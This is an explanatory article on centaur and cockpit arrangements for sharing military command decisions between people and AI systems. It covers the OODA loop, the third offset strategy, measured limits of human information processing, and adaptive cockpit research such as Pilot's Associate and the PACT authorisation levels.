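# Centaur and cockpit teams: how people and machines share military command decisions, and how human attention limits them

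## What centaur and cockpit teams are

Centaur teams and cockpit arrangements are two ways of dividing a military decision between people and machines. In a centaur team, a person and a machine work on the same decision, and the person stays in charge. In a cockpit arrangement, one or a few people see the situation and issue orders only through displays and controls that a machine runs. Armed forces are now pairing commanders and their staffs with AI systems that propose plans, rank targets and direct uncrewed vehicles. Most of these pairings resemble one of the two arrangements or mix them. It is still an open question whether they make better decisions than a person or a machine alone, especially when a decision must be made within minutes.

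### Command, plans and loops

Command and control is the authority and the process by which a commander directs forces towards a goal. The authority belongs to a person, and the process includes everything that brings that person reports and carries their orders to the forces: staff officers, maps, radios and, increasingly, software.

Much of a staff's work goes into courses of action, which are proposed plans for which forces do what, when and by what route. A staff usually drafts several and compares them. The commander then picks one, amends one or tells the staff to start again.

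John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. Commanders observe by collecting reports and orient by making sense of them using what they already know. They then decide on an action and carry it out, and its results become the next round's observations. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed, which is much of the reason armed forces want AI in their headquarters. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, predicted that new technology would permanently "change the human OODA loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*.

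A person is "in the loop" when a machine must wait for their approval before each action, and "on the loop" when it acts unless they stop it. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of each. The American C-RAM system defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks off the sky around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. The gun fires only after an operator confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way and presses a button. At least 30 countries had similar defences with a mode in which the weapon fires without approval and the operator can only interrupt it.

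Both phrases concern permission. Neither specifies what the person knows when giving it, which is where centaur and cockpit arrangements differ most.

### From chess to the Pentagon

The centaur idea comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled then asking, "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" He called the result Advanced Chess. In June 1998 he played the first match, a six-game contest against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, which ended 3–3. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* lists the software as Fritz 5 and ChessBase 7.0, with analysis engines that players could open with a mouse click. Players would form a plan, enter the moves they were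 considering, have the engine check for blunders and then choose a move.

Players came to call such a pairing a centaur, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. A 2005 freestyle tournament, open to any mix of people and computers, caught the Pentagon's attention. Two amateurs with three personal computers won it.

Work began using the story while developing what the Pentagon called the third offset strategy. An offset strategy counters an opponent's strength with a different kind of strength. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces, and from the 1970s it relied on precision-guided weapons. By 2014 Russia and China were acquiring guided weapons of their own. That November, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the initiative that included the third offset, though Hasik (2018) credits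 Work with originating the strategy.

The chess comparison entered defence writing over the following year. Scharre's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (March 2015) advised militaries to learn from centaur chess teams. By September, Work was using freestyle chess to calm fears of "killer robots", according to Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015). He told the story of the two amateurs again in November, at the Reagan National Defense Forum. Two days later, Scharre's *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) called Work's proposal "centaur warfighting". It predicted that hybrid teams would be the best in combat, as it said they were at chess, though the claim about chess now looks wrong.

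Work and Scharre's agreement is better read as one school of thought than as two independent judgements. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), Work ran CNAS before returning to the Pentagon, founded the research programme that Scharre led in 2015, and co-wrote its first study.

Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at CNAS that December, set out five building blocks for the strategy:

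- learning systems, for sifting data and for responses faster than a person can manage
- human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people make better decisions
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for infantry
- human-machine combat teaming, in which people operate alongside uncrewed vehicles, as the crews of Apache helicopters do with Gray Eagle drones
- networked semi-autonomous weapons, hardened against jamming and cyberattack

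A centaur team in a headquarters belongs under collaboration, while a pilot directing drones belongs under combat teaming, though the pilot may also need help with decisions. Work also made an exception for the fastest fights, so the centaur programme accepted from the start that some decisions are too quick for a centaur team. He cited Israel's Iron Dome, which holds its fire without human approval when it calculates that an incoming rocket will land on empty ground. He also said that no operator working at human speed could fight off a determined cyberattack.

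Scharre developed the idea most fully in 2016, in the CNAS report and in a law journal article, "Centaur Warfighting", both of which were about firing weapons. Later writers use the term more broadly. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies it to strategic planning, and *Conscientious Centaurs*, a 2025 journal article, uses it for human-machine teams in general. The term now covers both planning a campaign over weeks and approving a shot in seconds, which place very different demands on a person.

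### What the person is for

Scharre distinguishes three roles a human operator can play when a weapon selects and engages a target. As the essential operator, the person does something without which the weapon would miss or fail. As the moral agent, the person judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As the fail-safe, the person intervenes when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

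In an incident from the 1999 air war over Kosovo, one officer filled all three roles. On 17 April, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a weapon that the officer in the back seat steers by watching video from an infrared sensor in its nose. The crew had fired at coordinates from a headquarters and had not yet seen the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and appeared to show a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed an unmistakable Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. The officer was the essential operator because he guided the weapon, the moral agent because he judged that a church should not be hit for the sake of a radar, and the fail-safe because he aborted the strike.

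A person can fill some of these roles without filling all three. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but a crew that can see the target and call the bomb off still serves as moral agent and fail-safe. Airline pilots are largely fail-safes while the autopilot flies. Scharre expects machines to take over the essential operator's work in many tasks, often more accurately, and thinks the moral agent and the fail-safe will be far harder to automate.

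Scharre's case for combining people and machines starts from their different weaknesses. Machines are fast, precise and consistent, but brittle, meaning that they fail, often badly, outside the conditions their designers planned for. People are slower and less consistent, but they can use context that nobody programmed. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A person can also refuse an absurd order, such as one to fire on friendly troops, which a hacked weapon would carry out.

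Scharre's second reason is that human approval can keep one error from leading to another. If a person must approve every engagement, the operator can notice the first mistake before the second shot. Scharre compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

Petrov and the F-15E crew are single cases, chosen because the person got it right, so they illustrate the roles but don't show how often people perform them well. Scharre writes that operators need training and a culture of active involvement, or the human in the loop will be there "in name only". He adds in a footnote that in chess with only 30 to 60 seconds a move, the person adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He expected that threshold to lengthen as computers improved. Military decisions with a deadline of minutes fall between this fast chess and slower chess, so it is unclear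 whether a person would improve them.

Deveraux (2026) argues that US policy should stop concentrating on what an operator can do after switching on an autonomous weapon and instead define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement. On that view, a commander who sets the limits of a strike an hour beforehand is also exercising judgement, which a study of only the final button press would miss.

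### The cockpit arrangement

"Cockpit" is a descriptive label with no agreed definition. It compares a command post to an aircraft cockpit, where the pilot relies on machines to sense and control the aircraft. In cloud, the pilot reads the aircraft's height from an altimeter and its attitude from an artificial horizon. In many modern aircraft, the stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A command post works the same way when the commander sees only an on-screen picture combined from several sources and can give only orders that the controls allow.

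The F-35 fighter is a strong example. Its computers gather data from sensors all round the aircraft, correlate them and project the result inside the pilot's helmet. Breaking Defense reported an idea for how pilots could give orders to machines, which Work credited to Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon official. A pilot with four uncrewed wingmen would assign them tasks by turning six knobs. One setting would order them to scan a sector and fire on anything that failed to identify itself as friendly. The pilot could direct all four aircraft with almost no effort, but could assign only the tasks available on the knobs. In some research programmes, the machine also changes the display to suit the pilot's state.

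Work, however, gave the F-35 as his best example of human-machine collaboration, and the same article described the pilot as the human half of a centaur and the aircraft as the horse. The F-35 can be both a centaur and a cockpit because "centaur" describes who contributes to the decision, while "cockpit" describes what the person can see and do while making it. Both labels also apply when a machine recommends plans to an officer who sees the battle only through its screen. The useful question about any real system is how much the person can see and do without going through the display.

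The chess example doesn't show this problem, because both partners in Advanced Chess see the same complete and accurate board. A commander's picture of a battle is incomplete, and some of it may be enemy deception. The F-15E officer saved the church because he could see raw video. If his display had shown only a radar symbol at the given coordinates, he would have had no reason to turn away.

### One strike, two arrangements

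In a hypothetical case, a drone finds a mobile missile launcher parked on the edge of a town, and intelligence officers expect it to leave in 20 minutes. A major is the battle manager, the officer who assigns aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during a fight, and has two fighters and a tanker aircraft in the air. A clinic stands a few hundred metres from the launcher.

Suppose first that she works in a centaur team. The drone video, the radar tracks and a signals report go to both the machine and her staff. The machine identifies the launcher. A sergeant watching the same video notices an ambulance loading patients outside the clinic. By minute 4 the major has told the machine that the plan must hit the launcher before it moves, keep the blast away from the clinic and the road beside it, and keep the tanker out of missile range. The machine drafts three courses of action, with routes,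 fuel and timings. She asks why the second sends the fighters in from the north and learns that the machine has assumed a radar there is switched off. A staff officer has just heard by telephone that it is back on. The major enters the correction, the machine redrafts, and at minute 13 she chooses. A controller radios the order to the pilots, while the machine prepares the coordinates as a data message, which the controller checks before sending.

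Information passed between people and the machine several times in each direction. People gave the machine limits and it returned drafts, followed by a question, an answer, a correction, a new draft and a choice. The staff also had the video and the telephone, which gave them information the machine had not interpreted. All this took 13 of the 20 minutes.

In a cockpit arrangement, the major doesn't see the sensor feeds, which go only to the machine. At minute 2 her screen shows a red symbol marked "launcher, 88%", a shaded circle around the clinic and two ranked options, each with a time and a risk score. The machine has generated dozens of other options and discarded them without showing her. She selects the first option at minute 4, and the machine sends separate messages to the fighters and the tanker to carry it out.

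Here the machine shows her one screen of information, and she sends back a single selection. She has 16 minutes to spare and could use some of them to check the raw video, if her console offers it and something on the screen makes her suspicious. Nothing does, because the ambulance has no symbol and the news about the northern radar came in a telephone call that nobody entered into the system.

The major makes the choice in both versions, so she is in the loop in both. She would be on the loop if the machine sent its first option at minute 4 unless she cancelled it. In the cockpit, the display limits her as moral agent and fail-safe, because she can weigh only the harm it includes and catch only the errors that leave a trace there. The cockpit is also much faster, and if the launcher had been leaving in five minutes, the centaur team would have missed it. A well-built cockpit might also have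 marked the ambulance, which a tired staff might have overlooked.

### Minotaurs, and three comparisons

In a minotaur team, the machine directs and people carry out its instructions, the reverse of a centaur team. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, took the name from the mythical creature with a bull's head on a human body. They argued that future teams of people and machines are more likely to be minotaurs than centaurs.

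Claims about all these teams rest on comparisons that are easy to confuse. Suppose that, with 20 minutes for each problem, experienced planners working alone produce a sound plan 60 times in 100, the machine alone does so 80 times, and planners using the machine do so 75 times. (The figures are invented.)

When a headquarters tries out a new tool, it compares the team with a person working alone. Here the team does better, 75 to 60, which justifies giving planners the machine if the alternative is planners without it.

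The team does worse than the machine alone, 75 to 80, because the planners overrule good plans more often than they fix bad ones. An article in War on the Rocks describes teams that outperform both the person and the machine, and teams that do worse than the algorithm alone because people's instincts about working with it mislead them. Researchers use the term complementarity only when a team beats both the person alone and the machine alone, so a trial needs a machine-only group to detect it.

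If the machine produces 80 sound plans out of 100 and the human planners produce 60, a team of the two has to beat 80 to improve on its stronger member. The separate scores don't predict how well the two will do together. If the planners can solve the 20 problems the machine fails on, and can tell which those are, the team could score well above 80. If the planners fail on the same 20, they can't increase the number of sound plans, though someone may still want them there to answer for the strike.

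## How much can pass between machine and person

A machine can draft a plan in seconds, but an officer has to read it, keep enough of it in mind to judge it, make a choice and give an order. Psychologists have measured the speed of each step, in some cases since the 1950s. Together the steps set a team's internal bandwidth, which is how much usable information can pass each way between its people and machines in a given time.

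Information is usually measured in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on how people use computers, gives the information in a message as the negative binary logarithm of its probability, so surprising messages carry more information than expected ones. A report that a radar is still where it was yesterday therefore carries almost no information.

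### Taking it in

In their review *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the California Institute of Technology neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate reading speed from eye movements. A reader's eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters each time, or 28 to 45 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so reading takes in 28 to 45 bits a second. That seems high for staff work. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that a young adult reads non-fiction in their native English at 238 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is about 20 bits a second. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

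Listening is slower still. Zheng and Meister estimate its rate at 13 bits a second, based on 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. A machine could brief an officer faster than that, but *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations in determining auditory channel capacity for speech* reports that listeners' performance declined once speech reached about three times its natural rate, or nine syllables a second.

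People take in less from a glance at a picture than they think. In a 1956 experiment that Zheng and Meister describe, 50 people saw 16 line drawings together for half a second. All of them recognised at least one object, most recognised two and one person recognised three. If each drawing shows one of a thousand familiar things, identifying it conveys about 10 bits, so identifying two in half a second conveys about 40 bits a second. That is among the highest rates in Zheng and Meister's review. At the same pace, a battle manager would need four seconds to identify 16 symbols on a map, and more time to work out what they meant.

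### Holding it in mind

George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven chunks. A chunk is anything familiar enough to remember as one unit, such as a letter, a word or a stock phrase. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had offered seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan put the real limit at three to five chunks, based on a wide variety of experiments.

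Comparing three courses of action on time, risk, fuel and harm to civilians involves 12 judgements, about three times as many as a person can hold in mind at once. The commander therefore has to keep going back to the page or screen, and a realistic estimate of review time includes that rereading.

Memory contests give an idea of how fast people can take in information when they do nothing else. One champion studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. Zheng and Meister calculate this rate as about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, works out at about 5 bits a second. These are the best performers in the world, working in quiet rooms on unambiguous material.

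### Choosing, and giving the order

The Hick–Hyman law describes how long people take to respond to one of several signals. In 1952 William Hick had people respond to whichever of two to ten lamps flashed, in random order, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman measured the choices in bits the following year and got a straight line:

time = a + b × H

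Here H is the number of bits in the choice, a is a fixed time for noticing the signal and moving, and b is the extra time per bit. Zheng and Meister put the rate at about 5 bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. Going from two equally likely options to eight adds two bits, or about 0.4 seconds. If one of two options is right nine times in ten, the choice contains less than half a bit, and people make it faster on average than when the two are equally likely. A machine that ranks its suggestions and is usually right therefore speeds up the officer's choice.

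The law applies only when people already know the right response to each signal, as they did with the lamps in the experiments. Choosing one of three courses of action takes about 1.6 bits, which at Hick and Hyman's rate would need a third of a second. Commanders take longer because they must work out which course is right.

Pointing at a button follows a similar rule. Paul Fitts published it in 1954, after experiments in which practised volunteers moved their arms back and forth between small targets as fast as they could. In Fitts's law, the time to reach a target is again a fixed part plus a part proportional to difficulty. The difficulty in bits is log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A button 10 millimetres wide and 160 millimetres away has a difficulty of five bits. Fitts's volunteers managed 10 to 12 bits a second in short bursts, so they would take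 about half a second to reach it, and doubling its width would save a tenth of a second.

An officer can also speak the order. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits a second on average. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, but languages with more bits per syllable are spoken more slowly, so the rate is nearly the same in all of them.

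The figure of 39 measures how hard each syllable is to predict from the sounds of the language. Listeners who follow the words and the subject can predict much more, so they learn less from each syllable. Bergey and DeDeo estimate about 13 bits a second at the level of words, as reported in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). People convey information more slowly in a second language. Bradlow (2021), in *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech*, analysed recordings of standard texts in English, French and Spanish, and found that second-language speakers used more syllables for the same text and produced fewer of them a second. The same effect probably slows spoken orders in a multinational headquarters, though Bradlow did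 not study any.

The launcher example from the previous section shows how little time a team spends on transmission. In the cockpit version, the major sent the machine one bit when she picked one of two options. In the centaur version, she also had to send something like "The northern radar is back on". That is 29 characters, or about 30 bits at the English average of about one bit per character, and an average typist could type it in about seven seconds. Most of the extra minutes were spent learning that the radar mattered and what to do about it.

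### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's review led them to a single rough figure for all of this: human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their standard example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

The last term matters most. Treating every key as equally likely would give several bits per keystroke, but typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The calculation also leaves out how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text. In general, Zheng and Meister define a task, count only the differences in behaviour that affect the result, and divide the information in them by the time taken. At 10 bits a second, a person in effect picks one of about 1,000 possible actions every second.

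Rates in other activities are similar. A record-holder in blindfold Rubik's cube took in the position of the cube at just under 12 bits a second, and top players of the video game Tetris manage about 7. The full list runs from 5 to 50, so 10 is the middle of a wide range. Zheng and Meister say that many of the numbers are probably accurate to within a factor of two. They care more about the comparison with the senses, which collect around a billion bits a second, and an error of that size hardly affects that comparison.

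Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024). His objection matters for a pilot flying by hand, but much less for someone judging a plan. Sauerbrei called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

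It is less certain that thought itself is this slow. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the existing estimates all come from what people do with ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body can carry them out. Jiang still doubts that brain–computer interfaces would raise the useful rate by orders of magnitude, and Zheng and Meister expect such interfaces to run at about 10 bits a second too.

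Another problem is that bits do not measure how much a message matters. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, recalls that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about people applying it loosely. The theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while a person thinking is concerned with one particular message. "The convoy has stopped" and "the launcher has stopped" may carry the same number of bits but have very different consequences.

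For that reason, counting bits understates how much an expert takes in. Chess masters remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces that novices don't have, as Xie and Alanwar note, so the same handful of memory slots holds far more of the board. In an invented example, a radar screen shows 20 aircraft, each doing one of 16 things. Describing them one by one takes 80 bits. An experienced battle manager who knows a thousand typical formations can recognize this one as a feint covering a raid from the south, and picking one formation out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. At 10 bits a second, the novice needs eight seconds and the expert needs one. Both process bits at the same rate, but the expert's bits refer to knowledge that took years to build, including what usually happens next.

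Orders work the same way. Jiang writes that a few words can carry a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, and the words only have to update what they share. A brigade that has rehearsed four withdrawal plans can start one with two bits. Relying on shared knowledge is probably the best available way around the limit, but an enemy who knows the familiar patterns can imitate one, and people overestimate how much they share. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of 100 people that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that everyone else used the word as they did. A machine that labels a route "high risk" can cause the same misunderstanding.

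### The ceiling on speed-up

These limits put a ceiling on how much faster a machine can make a team. Take a planning problem that people need 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, to solve unaided. The machine drafts a plan in 10 seconds and a person reviews it for 300. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = unaided planning time ÷ (drafting time + review time) = 1,200 ÷ (10 + 300) ≈ 3.9

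Without the review, the machine would be 120 times faster than the people. The team's speed-up can approach but not exceed 4 (1,200 ÷ 300) when the review is included, however quickly the machine drafts. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

| Machine's drafting time | Team's total time | Team's speed-up | Machine alone |
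|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 900 seconds | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 120 seconds | 420 seconds | 2.9 times | 10 times |
| 10 seconds | 310 seconds | 3.9 times | 120 times |
| 1 second | 301 seconds | 3.99 times | 1,200 times |

A machine that drafts in two minutes already provides most of the possible time savings. One that drafts in 10 seconds, 12 times faster, saves the team less than two minutes more.

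The example is also a favorable case for the team, because the person accepts the first draft. If they send it back once and review the new version just as carefully, the total is 620 seconds and the speed-up falls to 1.9. After three rejections the team has spent 1,240 seconds and would have been quicker without the machine.

In 300 seconds, a person reading 238 words a minute can read about 1,200 words once, with no time left to think. Three plans of 400 words each would take the full 300 seconds. A machine that can write 30 plans doesn't help unless someone or something narrows them down first, because people consider options one at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves this way, according to Zheng and Meister.

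Shortening the review to 60 seconds raises the ceiling to 20 times. A clearer display could shorten it, but so could an officer who stops checking, and the review time alone doesn't show which has happened. Five officers could also each check a fifth of the plan, but then nobody has read the whole plan, and they may miss a conflict between two parts of it unless they talk to each other, which they can do only at the speed of speech.

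Planning is only part of the OODA loop. If the forces need an hour to carry out the order, cutting planning from 1,200 seconds to 310 shortens the total from 80 minutes to about 65, a speed-up of 1.2. Fast planning helps most where action follows almost at once, as in missile defence, but there a five-minute review would take longer than the attack.

### Radio, interface and understanding

"Bandwidth" can mean at least three things in a headquarters, and money spent on one does not necessarily help with the others.

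Radio bandwidth is how much data units can send each other per second. Streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second, according to the New York Times, so a link with that capacity can carry only one such feed from a drone to a command post. Distance, terrain and jamming reduce bandwidth.

The data rate at the interface is how much information the displays can present and the controls can accept in a given time. An interface can present far more than a person can follow, such as ten videos at once in front of one officer. It can also accept too little: if an order form has no field for "keep the road by the clinic open", the officer can't send that instruction through it, however fast the network is.

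The person's understanding is how much of the incoming information they can absorb, relate to what they already know and act on. The measurements above concern this limit and probably overstate it, because most come from practised people doing clear tasks. Jiang similarly distinguishes between the number of signals a brain implant can record, the information a computer can decode from them, and what the user can confirm and express. Recording more signals doesn't let the user confirm and express proportionately more.

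Data has to pass all three limits on its way to a decision, so the tightest one determines the speed, and sometimes that is the radio link. In *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), a collection from the US Air Force's university press, the historian Lawrence Freedman notes how much effort in the war in Ukraine goes into disrupting enemy communications. A commander whose last report is an hour old because of jamming needs a better link more than a better screen. In a foreword to the same book, General James Rainey, then head of US Army Futures Command, writes that the quality of the interface determines how effective people and technology will be together. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it wherever the radio link is adequate.

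Once the link is good enough, improving it further only sends more data to the same screen and the same officer. She still reads at the same speed, holds about four items in memory and has 300 seconds for review. If the command post goes from one drone feed to ten, she still follows one at a time, so either other people watch the other nine or a machine selects which one she sees.

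## Cockpits that choose what the person sees

In an adaptive cockpit, software selects what the person sees, such as one drone feed out of ten, and updates the selection as the fight and the person's workload change. Engineers have built experimental versions for aircraft since the 1980s, so most of the early evidence comes from pilots rather than headquarters staff.

### The cycle, step by step

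Throughout a flight, the software in most designs repeatedly assesses the situation, estimates how busy the pilot is, and chooses what to display and how. If the pilot has too much to do, the software takes over some tasks and later hands them back.

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental system for two-person attack helicopters, shows the display steps in detail. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes a two-minute scenario in which a scouting helicopter meets an unexpected enemy. The software merges the sensor reports into one picture, then compares both that picture and the crew's actions with a stored model of every task the crew might perform. Sensors can miss small-arms fire, for example, but a burst of evasive flying and weapon movement suggests that the crew has encountered a threat. The software uses either kind of evidence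 to switch the current task from inbound flight to "actions on contact".

Each task in the model has a ranked list of the information it needs. On contact with the enemy, the software typically fills each crew member's three screens with a sensor page, a map and a flight page. It takes route lines off the map, adds symbols for the threats and the areas they can hit, and zooms in around them. If the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. The software then recommends a firing position in a pop-up window, and moves the window if it would cover an important enemy symbol.

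The software chooses between possible layouts by scoring each one. It counts unmet information needs and departures from what pilots expect, and adds an estimate of the workload the tasks would impose. It keeps searching for a better layout until time runs out.

The form of a message matters as well as its content. *The Cognitive Cockpit* (Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a pilot under missile attack who is searching the sky and would probably miss a sign flashing on the instrument panel, so the software plays the words "Deploy Flares" instead.

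The software can take over a task only with the crew's permission, which they can give before take-off. Miller's example is the spot report, a message describing what the crew has found. The pilots can reserve it for the copilot, let the software prepare it for the copilot's approval, or let the software handle it alone.

Kollmorgen and colleagues report that developers had great success in deciding when to switch help on, but did not know how to switch it off without a "yo-yo effect". As an invented example, suppose a pilot's workload is 90 on a scale of 100, and the software steps in above 80. It takes over the radio and workload drops to 60, so it gives the radio back and workload returns to 90. A lower threshold for handing back, say 50, stops the repeated switching. But the software then keeps the radio until some other part of the flight gets easier, and the pilot has to catch up on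 the messages in between. QinetiQ, a British defence company, was trying to forecast quiet periods so that help could end during one.

### Two associates for American pilots

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the US Air Force set up the Pilot's Associate programme for single-seat fighters in the mid-1980s. Separate computer programs assessed the situation, checked the aircraft's systems, planned the mission, suggested tactics and managed the displays, and a sixth coordinated the others.

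Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of the DARPA initiative behind Pilot's Associate, describes Lockheed's first major demonstration of the system in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster computers.

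Combining the programs was harder, because each had its own objective and together they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a graph of plans and goals, which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do. The system still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the positions that would result. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach operational aircraft, and two of the programme's managers wrote that it "often needed nonexistent technology".

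The early demonstrations produced no measured gain in combat performance. In Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop, the managers claimed significant potential benefits based on preliminary studies and subjective evaluations. They put off experimental validation until a fourth demonstration. So far, they had shown that several expert programs could work together, though slowly, in a simulated cockpit.

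The Army's helicopter version got a better test. In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews flew realistic missions in a Boeing simulator, after about 25 hours of training each. Each crew flew two full missions with the associate and two without it. The simulated helicopter had the same advanced sensors and targeting equipment in both cases, so the comparison isolated the software that connected them and managed the displays.

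The pilots rated their workload on a standard questionnaire at an average of 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They also rated themselves more effective with the associate at several kinds of mission, by a little over half a point on a five-point scale, but their ratings on the workload questionnaire's performance item did not differ significantly between the two versions. Miller was still waiting for the analysis of objective performance data, so these results do not show whether the crews found more targets or survived longer.

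They also cover only part of the cycle. The developers lacked the time and money to build task allocation into the simulation, so the software never took a job off an overloaded pilot. It inferred the crew's intentions for only one task, actions on contact, and sometimes switched to that task when the pilots meant to fly past the enemy.

All eight pilots nevertheless left every display function on, though they could have turned any of them off. Miller takes that as a sign of trust. One likely reason is a small panel of four buttons that showed the software's estimate of the mission phase and each crew member's main task, and let the pilots correct it. A pilot who saw the map change could check the panel to find out why.

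The Army and Boeing, who had developed the system, then tested it in an Apache helicopter and believed it was ready for operational aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power*. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reports that the $80 million contract ended after six years and that the results went to Boeing's uncrewed combat aircraft programme.

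### Six levels of permission

British researchers started from a different problem, that of pilots who black out or lose track of which way is up. Their first idea was a "safety net" that would take control of the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall in their 2002 conference paper, *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, that pilots were guarded about the idea and that overriding their authority "proved hard to sell".

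The Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project looked for ways to help pilots while leaving them in charge. One module assessed the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. A second estimated the pilot's state. A third compared their outputs with the mission plan and selected what to display or automate.

What the third module could do depended on a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, or PACT. It has six levels:

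| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing on its own | Full authority |
| 1 | At call | Advise if the pilot asks | Full authority |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without waiting for a request | Full authority |
| 3 | In support | Act if the pilot authorises it | Authorise |
| 4 | Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes it | Revoke |
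| 5 | Automatic | Act | Interrupt |

The pilot is in the loop at level 3 and on the loop at level 4. A pilot might set route changes to level 3 but flares to level 4, because an incoming missile leaves no time for approval.

Settling this beforehand addresses a worry that the Pilot's Associate managers raised in the Wright Laboratory volume. If software picks up and drops tasks according to the pilot's workload, the pilot may not know who is doing what. Human crews solve this by developing, over many flights, an unwritten contract about who does which job and when, and PACT makes part of that contract explicit.

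PACT covers actions and advice, but none of its levels restricts what the display may leave out. A pilot with full authority at level 2 may still be making decisions from a display that omits information.

Taylor and colleagues say the project showed that its approach was feasible in one demanding scenario, in which a threat appeared suddenly and the pilot had to use defensive equipment and find a new route. Disorientation contributed to a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000. Those accidents killed 60 people and cost over $1.4 billion, and Taylor and colleagues write that automation could save all of it. To do that, a system would have to prevent every such accident, which is much harder than helping a pilot through one scenario.

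### Measuring workload from the body

A list of tasks is a crude guide to workload, because the same tasks can overwhelm one pilot and bore another. In the 1970s, DARPA was already paying for research on using signals from the pilot's own body instead (Gomer, Beideman and Levine, 1979, *The Application of Biocybernetic Techniques to Enhance Pilot Performance During Tactical Missions*).

In the version Kollmorgen and colleagues describe, sensors record electrical activity from the scalp, heart and eyes. A filter removes disturbances such as blinks and large head movements. Engineers then train a neural network on recordings for which they know the pilot's workload, and the network classifies new recordings by workload as they arrive.

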